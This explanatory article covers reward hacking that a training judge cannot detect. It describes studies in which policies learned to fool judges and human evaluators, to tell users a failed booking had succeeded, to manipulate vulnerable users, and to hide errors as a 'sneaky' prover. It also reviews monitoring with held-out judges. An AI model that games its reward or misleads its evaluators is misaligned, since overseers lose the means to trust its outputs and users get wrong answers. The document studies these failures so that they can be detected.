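# Detecting failures that the training judge cannot see

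## What is a hidden failure, and why do the judge's own scores not show it?

A hidden failure is a wrong answer that the judge's scores count as a success. Developers usually start by training an AI language model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The model then produces answers, a judge scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the well-scored ones more likely. The judge may be a person, another AI model or a program that runs tests. Developers use its scores to measure how good the answers are, but every judge makes mistakes. The model can therefore raise its scores by doing the task better or by producing more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

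Suppose a company is training a model to answer patients' questions, and a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer, and a second AI model, the training judge, accepts or rejects it. Approval is the share of answers that the judge accepts. Optimization means changing the policy so that the judge scores its outputs higher. The developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and can compare the one from step 100 with the one from step 500.

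An answer can read well and still be wrong. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some blood pressure tablets, harm the kidneys, so an answer that calls the combination always safe is wrong. The best available verdict on an answer is its gold label, which here might come from several doctors with as much time as they need. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied training on human ratings in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They took gold labels for reading questions from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and gold labels for programs from test suites averaging 34 tests. Labels of this quality cost too much to supply for every answer in training, so developers use a cheaper judge.

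### Graceful degradation and concealed failure

A judge can err by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts. Both rates depend on the set of outputs as well as the judge, so the same judge can have a low FPR on one policy's mistakes and a high FPR on another's.

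Suppose optimization has stopped making the medical answers better. In graceful degradation, true quality levels off or falls slowly, and the remaining errors are no harder to catch than before. The judge still rejects them at the same rate, so approval levels off or falls along with quality, which warns the developers. In a concealed failure, approval keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, because the judge accepts more of the wrong answers.

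Telling the two cases apart requires both the true quality and the false-positive rate, and the judge's scores provide neither. True quality alone is not enough because it may follow the same curve in both cases. The false-positive rate alone is not enough because it can rise while a policy is truly improving, if the few errors that remain are subtle.

These definitions don't require an intention to deceive. A concealed failure can arise from ordinary training on an ordinary judge. It is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the training judge instead of doing the task.

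### What approval measures

The relation between approval and quality follows from counting. Let C be the share of outputs that are correct. The judge accepts a fraction TPR of these, which contributes C × TPR to approval. The remaining share, 1 − C, is wrong, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of it. Every accepted output belongs to exactly one of the two groups, so

approval = C × TPR + (1 − C) × FPR.

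Suppose half of the medical answers are correct before training, and the judge accepts 85% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It then approves 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.625, or 62.5%, of all answers. After some weeks of training, it approves 69.25%. At least three different changes during training could explain this increase.

| | C | TPR | FPR | Approval | Wrong answers among those accepted |
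|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 62.5% | 32.0% |
| After: more answers are correct | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 69.25% | 20.2% |
| After: the judge accepts more wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.535 | 69.25% | 38.6% |
| After: the judge accepts more correct answers | 0.50 | 0.985 | 0.40 | 69.25% | 28.9% |

If the policy has improved, a patient who receives an accepted answer has about a one-in-five chance of being misinformed. If the failure is concealed, the chance is nearly two in five, which is worse than before training began. The dashboard shows 69.25% in both cases. With the true-positive rate held at 0.85, any value of C between zero and about 0.81 can produce that same figure, given the right false-positive rate. For example, a policy that never gave a correct answer would reach it if the judge accepted 69.25% of the wrong ones.

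A policy can learn to avoid a judge's mistaken rejections, as in the table's last row. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic problems with a judge that rejected every correct answer written in English. One policy learned to answer in Chinese. Another kept answering in English but added repetitive words that confused the program used to detect the language. Approval can therefore also rise without the policy giving more correct answers or the judge accepting more wrong ones.

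The same arithmetic applies to medical testing. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating how common a disease is, points out that populations with different true rates of disease can have similar rates of positive tests, depending on the test's errors. Someone who has measured those errors can solve the identity for the true rate. A later section covers this correction, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies to AI judges.

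Even a fuller record of training, with every answer, every verdict and every change to the policy, cannot in general settle what the single approval figure leaves open. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) They compare two possible worlds, one where every answer the judge accepts is correct and another where some accepted answers are wrong. The judge returns the same verdicts in both worlds, so training unfolds the same way and leaves the same record. An alarm computed from that record must go off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

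The proof assumes that the record contains no information about correctness except the judge's verdicts. A textbook, or a doctor who reads the logged answers, adds such information. Monitoring can therefore still work, but only if it adds some knowledge or assumption about what a correct answer looks like.

### Why optimization raises the false-positive rate

So far, a hidden failure is only one of several explanations that fit the numbers. But there is reason to expect one, because training favors errors the judge misses over those it catches.

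In a common training method, group relative policy optimization, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the judge marks each one 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose that, of eight answers to the ibuprofen question, three are correct and accepted, two are wrong and accepted, and three are wrong and rejected. The average mark is 0.625, so each accepted answer gets about +0.77 and each rejected one about −1.29. Training therefore reinforces each of the two accepted errors as strongly as each correct answer.

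Repeating this over many questions reduces the errors that the judge catches, but not the ones it misses. In the next round, the judge therefore accepts a larger share of the policy's wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed.

In the earlier example, suppose the judge accepts 10% of crude wrong medical answers and 70% of polished ones. If each kind makes up half of the errors, the false-positive rate is 40%. If training shifts the mix until 72.5% of the errors are polished, the rate becomes 0.275 × 0.10 + 0.725 × 0.70 = 0.535. This is the hidden failure in the table, and it occurs with no change in the number of correct or wrong answers.

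Egashira and colleagues observed such a shift under controlled conditions. They knew the right answer to every arithmetic problem and planted known faults in an otherwise perfect judge. When the judge accepted a fixed share of wrong answers at random, the false-positive rate stayed constant because the policy had no pattern to learn. When the judge instead accepted any answer close enough to the true one, the false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50 of 500. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the policy received little useful signal, and its true accuracy stalled below the level reached with a faultless judge.

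A low false-positive rate at the start of training did not protect against failure. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near-misses that the judge accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true answer. This judge initially made strictly fewer mistakes, but training against it ended worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed the policy towards systematic over- or underestimates.

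The damage also depended on what behavior the judge's errors rewarded. When the judge accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and 64.3% of its answers were correct. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code-like text that ended in an arbitrary number, and 0.6% were correct. With a faultless judge, 85.6% were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such judging errors, reports these results.

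The same survey, however, includes cases where selection did not amplify the judge's errors. C. Zhang (2026) trained a policy on short programming exercises whose tests let some wrong programs pass. This inflated the training reward, but the accepted errors did not multiply over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests did not suffer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Still, the conclusion fits the mechanism, because training cannot reinforce an error into a habit if the policy cannot reliably repeat it.

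Moya and colleagues turned this competition between correct answers and accepted errors into a condition. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, the quantity in the last column of the table. Let g, h and n be the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters most quickly raises the (log) probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected outputs respectively. For a fixed judge that accepts every correct answer, q grows at a given moment exactly when

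(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0.

The left-hand term is positive when the changes that move the policy from rejected outputs towards correct ones favour accepted errors even more. A confident clinical tone might do this if it helps good medical answers a little and bad ones a lot. The term can also be negative, in which case real learning restrains accepted errors. The right-hand term is never negative and grows with q. Accepted errors therefore make it easier for more to arise, but the condition holds only at a given moment and does not guarantee runaway growth.

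In their simulations with simple policies, the outcome depended on what share of accepted outputs were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell while reward kept rising. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a judge that checked only the last two digits. Each question came with a hint that had a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds, the judge accepted 99.4% of the answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the hint made the error very easy for the model to find, the experiment shows how large the gap between approval and correctness can get, but it is little evidence of how often such gaps occur.

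The medical example has a real counterpart that is closer to ordinary practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. It graded each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria checked one by one. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three much stronger models check the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. All three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Each setting had only one training run, but the rise under the weak judge recurred with two larger policies.

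### Four reasons why a judge misses an error

The selection argument applies to any error that the judge accepts, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for detection, because a check can catch an error only if it doesn't share the weakness that made the judge accept it.

A judge may lack the knowledge or skill to recognise an error, such as a false claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with a certain tablet. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally better judges, though extra ability helped little on the hardest ones. Stronger models also made errors that were harder to spot. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one.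 The strong model's mistakes tended to appear in consistent, well-organised reasoning, while weaker models contradicted themselves.

Nobody had trained those models against that judge, so part of a rise in the false-positive rate between two checkpoints may come from a more capable policy, even without selection for fooling the judge. Wen and colleagues reduced a related confound by computing the rate only on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed could not produce the difference.

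A more skilled judge is the natural remedy. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI grading in medicine, warns that a judge from the same model family as the policy may be unable to recognise the errors that family tends to make.

Even a skilled judge cannot detect a failure if it lacks the necessary information. For example, a dose may be right for most adults but dangerous for a patient whose kidney disease appears in a record the judge never sees. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who wanted to know what it costs, on average, to build another storey onto a home. The AI system looked up three passages, then answered that they did not contain enough information to work out a price. A judge that saw only the reply found no fault with it in three attempts. The judge immediately flagged the reply when it also saw the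 passages, because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

They then measured the effect on a collection of claims that people had checked against source documents. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for the missing sources. Human evaluators have the same limitation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a mathematical study of training on human feedback, shows that evaluators who see only part of what happened can reward behaviour that merely looks good to them. It also describes a case in which human evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

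Sometimes the judge has the skill and information to detect a fault, but the rubric has no criterion for it. A rubric might require a medical answer to mention side effects, name alternatives and advise seeing a doctor. An answer can do all of this and still contain a false statement that no criterion covers. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of content such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% went to checking truth or penalising unwanted content. Strong AI judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the better judge over the original model on 85.8% of the medical questions. When the same judges gave an overall verdict without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy had gained about one point in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.9 in conciseness.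 A more accurate judge would not have fixed this, because it would have applied the same criteria, only more faithfully.

Finally, a judge that could recognise an error may still score the output too highly because of a feature that has no bearing on correctness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls this systematic response to irrelevant features judgment bias, and distinguishes it from judgment error, which comes from limited knowledge or reasoning. To study judgment bias, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treated a judge's score as quality plus bias and added chosen biases, including a bonus for answers that praised themselves and one for particular words. In six of eight settings, the policy found the bonus after 68 to 478 steps, and the rewarded score kept rising while the score without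 the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, a policy trained without an added bias scored 47.4, while one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, down from 42.8 before training.

Real judges have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a response that was only a colon, and a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" with no answer. Stock phrases and single symbols like these led even large models to accept wrong answers. The open model Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%.

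## Does training on human approval make wrong answers harder to catch?

Many tricks that fool an AI judge, such as an answer that consists only of the words "Thought Process:", would not fool a person, and a developer who reads a few outputs will notice them. Other errors could be harder to notice because the reward often comes from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions become the reward. If the raters trust a confident tone too much, the reward model can learn the same weakness, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it. The resulting errors might then get past people too, including the developers who check the results.

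Wen and colleagues tested this with paid evaluators and found that they accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained on human approval. Other researchers later re-examined the code and found faults that limit how far the result generalises. The dispute is mostly about what the training judge could see.

### How the experiment worked

The design separates three rewards. The true reward is the gold label. The human reward is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward comes from the training judge, an automatic stand-in for such a person. A policy that exploits the training judge raises only the training reward. To mislead people too, it has to learn behavior that works on evaluators not involved in its training.

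The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The policy, built on Meta's small open model Llama-2-7B, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models as training judges. They trained a general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers, and a task-specific one on 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments of the kind the policy would write.

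For programming, the researchers used APPS, a set of hard coding problems, and a policy built on Deepseek-Coder-7B. No large collection of human verdicts on such programs existed, so they first watched how evaluators worked. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training judge accepted any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. The gold labels correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

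For 250 questions per dataset, people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which policy had written each one. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had already dismissed recruits who were careless or agreed with everything, and they paid more for correct verdicts. Still, most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the readers had to skim the passage and rely on the argument.

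### What people accepted before and after training

Correctness barely moved in any of the three settings, while approval rose in all of them.

| Task and training judge | Change in approval | Evaluator error, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
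| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluator error is the share of verdicts that were wrong, whether they accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Each reading question had two options, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

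The researchers chose 200 of the 250 questions in each dataset so that both policies were right on half and both were wrong on the other half. Each false-positive rate uses only the half that both got wrong, so it is based on roughly 100 questions. The researchers reweighted the other figures to match the full mix of questions.

In the setting with the task-specific reward model, approval rose by only 6.0 points while evaluator error rose by 15.6. Evaluator error equals C × (1 − TPR) + (1 − C) × FPR, where C is the share of outputs that are correct, TPR is the share of correct outputs that readers accepted, and FPR is the share of incorrect outputs they accepted. Subtracting error from approval gives C × (2 × TPR − 1), so if C stays the same, the difference can change only when TPR does. The difference fell by 9.6 points, which implies that TPR fell by nearly 10 percentage points, since about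 half of the answers were correct. The extra rejections of correct answers partly offset the extra acceptances of wrong ones, so a developer watching approval would have seen only a modest gain.

The readers used their full three minutes on both policies. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so a loss of effort does not explain their mistakes. Error rose for 76% of the readers in the general setting, 71% in the task-specific one and 90% of the programmers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The increase was statistically clear for reading (p = 0.003 in both settings) but only just significant for the ten programmers (p = 0.049).

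The readers also became surer of their mistakes, marking more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. The programmers moved mainly to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. These figures only roughly reflect what people believed, because the payment scheme discouraged them from answering "unsure".

### How the wrong answers changed

Wen and colleagues used the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts to work out why the errors had become more convincing. Both the original and the trained policy invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. When asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do, the trained policy defended the wrong option with what looked like quoted passages full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. In other cases, the trained policy picked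 real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the policy might start by arguing for one option and end by arguing for the other, which readers caught easily. After training, it argued for the same option throughout, and its errors were more often subtle ones about cause and effect in an otherwise orderly argument.

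Wrong programs also became harder to catch after training. The original policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained policy's could pass all three to five, although training had never used those tests. In one case, the evaluator caught the error in the original policy's program, which passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but missed the error in the trained policy's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, more complex branching, and fewer of the boundary errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on simple tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

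If the training judge and a human evaluator rely on the same shortcut, an output that passes the judge will often pass the evaluator too. This helps explain how a policy can mislead people it has never dealt with, even without a model of how they evaluate.

### Training on the true reward, and a probe that failed

The researchers also trained policies on the true reward, using the known answers for reading and every available test for programming. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. The reading policy received no reward for its explanations, so they tended to be unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The training algorithm was the same, which suggests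 that the training judge caused most of the harm.

Since people missed the errors, Wen and colleagues tried to detect them by applying a probe to the policy. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They adapted one that other researchers had built to catch a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. The original method records the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracts one set from the other. This gives a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a new output's activations lie along it. Wen and colleagues replaced this measurement with a small neural network and searched for the settings that worked best.

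Probing scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so guessing gives 50%. On the policy trained with the two easiest tests, even the best version did little better than guessing. A likely reason is that the sleeper agent had a separate mode for sabotage, which a probe can recognise, while the trained policy wrote its wrong programs in the same way as its right ones. The experiment did not establish the cause, but it does show that a detector's success on planted sabotage is weak evidence that it will find errors that arise from ordinary training.

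### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They published a first version on the online forum LessWrong in December 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR included the work among its 2026 blog posts. They first reran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the training reward rose while accuracy slipped.

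But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The checkpoint that came with the code, saved before reinforcement learning began, already answered B to 88.5% of the questions. A policy that ignores the question gets about half of these questions right, roughly the accuracy in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the text that the policy received. The code kept only 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still settled the answer. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage had too little information in 88.6% of the training cases and 86.4% of the validation cases. It could do the underlying task with the full text, answering 95% and 92% of the questions correctly. Because the instruction asked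 whether the excerpt settled the answer unambiguously, some of these excerpts may still have allowed a better-than-chance guess.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but none of the passage. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the passages. Suppose two stories raise the same question, but the right answer is A for one and B for the other. A reward model that sees neither story must give the same argument for A the same score both times. The policy therefore gains nothing just by switching from the wrong answer to the right one. It can raise its reward only by changing the argument, for instance by making it more fluent or adding apparent quotations. The policy usually could not have found the right answer anyway, because it lacked most of the passage.

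The code for the programming experiment had a milder version of the fault. It cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which removed the end of about a third of them (Chandna and colleagues give both 30% and 35%). It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. That would explain some of the loss of readability without any pressure to mislead. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if the cuts accounted for most of the programming result.

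Chandna and colleagues then made three changes to the reading experiment. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, because the average passage was too long for Llama 2. And they rewrote the instructions so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model could see which quotations really came from the passage. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. (Their training curve runs from 36% to 70%.) In a control run, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the policy's passages and hid the passages from the reward model again.

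| | Passage cut for the policy and hidden from the reward model | Full passage for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | Accuracy slips from about 52% to about 50% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | Accuracy stays close to guessing | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

### How far the criticism reaches

The bottom row of the table is good evidence that the missing text kept the policy from learning the task. With the same model and instructions, the policy answered 72% of the questions correctly when it had the full passages, but was guessing without them. The original reading experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that RLHF in general raises approval without raising correctness, because its policy had almost no opportunity to become more correct.

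The table gives much weaker support to another of their conclusions. Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking in their simulation was entirely due to the missing information. But they report that the hacking did not return when they reintroduced both faults in the control run, so the faults alone were not enough to produce it with the newer model and instructions. Nobody tested whether Llama 2 would have stopped hacking with the full passages. They also did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions, citing a tight computing budget (each run took eight high-end processors about three days). They respond that the original result is fragile either way, because a newer model or slightly more realistic instructions made it disappear. That is a fair objection to generalising from the result, but it is a different conclusion from saying that the missing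 information caused all the hacking.

The disappearance of reward hacking also depends on a narrow definition. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises and accuracy falls. The control run did not meet this definition because its accuracy stayed near the level of guessing instead of falling, but the reward still rose, judging by their description of the reward curves. That pattern would fit a concealed failure, but they did not report whether the judge came to accept a larger share of wrong answers.

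A larger gap is that the re-examination, which reran one of the three settings, repeated no part of the human study. It showed that accuracy can rise once the policy and its judge have the facts, but not whether the remaining wrong answers, about 28% of the total, were easier or harder for a person to catch. A policy can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues argue that fooling the reward model is broadly a precondition for fooling people, so their result makes a large effect on people less likely. But it does not replace measuring that effect, and no later study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the faults repaired.

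The dispute weakens the programming result less than the reading results. The training judge for programming had the text it needed, because it ran the programs. It was weak because it used two easy tests, and evaluators do use a few easy tests in practice. However, the researchers chose that judge by hand, so this was not RLHF with a reward model learned from ratings. The evidence also comes from only ten students, and the cuts to prompts and programs may have influenced the result.

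### The original researchers' reply

The LessWrong version includes a reply from the original researchers. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to simulate flawed supervision, and that they did not instruct the policy to deceive, train it on examples of deception or write a reward for deceiving. In their view, an exploitable reward does not make training an intentional attempt to produce misbehaviour. They also defend the missing passage as realistic, since people with limited time cannot check a long text for every answer, and point to earlier studies in which judges had less information than the models they judged. They add that popular training software commonly cuts the policy's input and that many companies lack the computing power for long texts.

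The reply makes a reasonable case for using a judge with limited information, since real raters often lack time or access to the facts. But the evaluators in this experiment could search the passage for three minutes, while the reward model that stood in for them had no access to it. The earlier studies also gave judges more help. Chandna and colleagues point out that a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine and that, in some versions, a second debater argued the other side. Without such aids, an invented quotation can receive as high a reward as a real one.

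The reply is less convincing about the policy. A time-limited judge is a realistic problem, but that doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. If the policy could have earned reward honestly, which it mostly couldn't, it might have learned that giving correct answers was the easier way to persuade the judge.

Chandna and colleagues also say that the original paper never mentioned these choices, which is nearly right. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so readers could not tell from it which of the two had seen the text. The paper described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, so readers had reason to think the results showed what ordinary training does. The original researchers now call the experiment a "model organism", meaning a deliberately simplified case for studying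 a problem, and accept that intention is a matter of degree.

### Evidence from other experiments

Human verdicts on optimized outputs are scarce, but Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected one other large set in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. It contains 15,983 verdicts from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. One policy was rewarded only for correct final answers, which a program checked. It became much better at the problems, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer as the policy solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the policy could not reliably solve.

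The policy in this study was trained without a judge, and outputs can become harder to check simply because nothing rewards clarity. A rise in evaluator error is therefore not enough to show that a policy has learned to exploit its judge. The study also reports overall accuracy, which mixes wrong solutions that people accepted with right ones that they rejected. Wen and colleagues provide more informative evidence here, because they measured false-positive rates separately and found that training on the true reward raised them much less than training on the flawed judges did.

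Kirchner and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct, and a much larger one, the prover, to write them. The prover spent half its time in a "helpful" role, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and half in a "sneaky" role, rewarded for wrong solutions that did. In each round, a new verifier learned from the solutions of earlier provers, including those that had fooled previous verifiers. Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the prover's solutions before this training and more often correct, though less often than when correctness alone earned reward. So training against an automatic judge can also make outputs easier for people to check, provided that the judge learns from known answers. A verifier as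 large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable.

Two further results from the same project address concealed failure more directly, but the evidence is weak. Contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on. Another prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, which is the closest match to ordinary RLHF. Its accuracy collapsed, but contractors judged its solutions about as well in later rounds as in earlier ones. Both findings come from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues themselves describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The sneaky prover was also explicitly instructed to hide its mistakes, so its success shows that a model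 can make subtle errors, but not that ordinary training will produce them.

In some applications, the reward comes from users instead of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it reported the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to discourage the user from travelling, or to keep asking questions as if nothing had happened.

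In another scenario, users talked to the policy as if to a therapist, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the policy learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the others sound advice. Average ratings or a small random sample could easily miss this failure. Filtering problem conversations out of the training data with AI judges helped in some cases, but in others the policy learned subtler forms of manipulation.

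Language models played all of these users, so the study doesn't directly measure how often real people would fall for such behaviour. It does show how a policy can learn the behaviour from ratings alone. Micah Carroll worked on both this study and the re-examination, which accepts that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in deployed products but questions how much the same thing happens with paid raters in ordinary RLHF. A later section covers one case from a deployed product, OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o.

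*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF changes a model's language. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common over the same training: empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. This would make errors harder to catch only if evaluators failed to notice the misleading parts, and the experiment did not test whether they missed them or noticed them and did not mind.

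### What survives the dispute

The re-examination leaves the human verdicts intact but changes the explanation for them. Evaluators who could consult the passage, and who earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers from one trained policy and 41.0% of those from its predecessor on the same questions. These increases came from policies that had mostly been unable to find the right answer and were trained against judges that could not have recognised it. They show how large the effect can be under such conditions, but they are a poor estimate of its size in a well-built training process.

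The explanation for the effect also still holds, because it does not depend on this one experiment. Training strengthens whatever the judge rewards, and if people share the judge's weakness, they will tend to accept the same errors. The programming result is the best direct evidence for this in people, but it comes from ten evaluators and a training judge the researchers built themselves.

The dispute has also made one cause much clearer than it was in the original paper. In these experiments, judges that could not see the relevant facts rewarded persuasion, although nobody had intended this. A reward model that never saw the passage could reward only the argument, and the policy's arguments became more persuasive while its answers did not improve. The simulated travellers could not see that the booking had failed, and the policy learned to report a success. When the reward model could read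 the passage and check the quotations, reward and accuracy rose together.

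## What does a stronger judge kept out of training reveal?

Wen and colleagues needed known answers and 45 paid evaluators to show that a policy's errors had become harder to catch. Developers cannot repeat such a study every few hundred training steps, and for many tasks, such as medical advice, they have no answer key. A cheaper check uses a held-out judge, a second AI judge that is stronger than the training judge and whose verdicts never become rewards.

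At each checkpoint, the policy answers a fixed set of questions that it never trains on, and both judges grade the same answers. Training doesn't use the held-out judge's grades as reward, so it does not directly select for errors that this judge misses. If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score stalls or falls, the further rise probably comes from errors that only the training judge accepts.

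The paired verdicts also give an estimate of the training judge's false-positive rate. Suppose the medical policy answers 400 questions at each checkpoint, and the held-out judge rejects 200 of the answers each time. If the training judge accepts 80 of the rejected answers at the first checkpoint and 107 at the second, its estimated false-positive rate has risen from 40% to 53.5%, as in the concealed failure described earlier. The estimate depends on the held-out judge's accuracy, because if that judge wrongly rejects an answer that the training judge correctly accepts, the acceptance is counted as a false positive.

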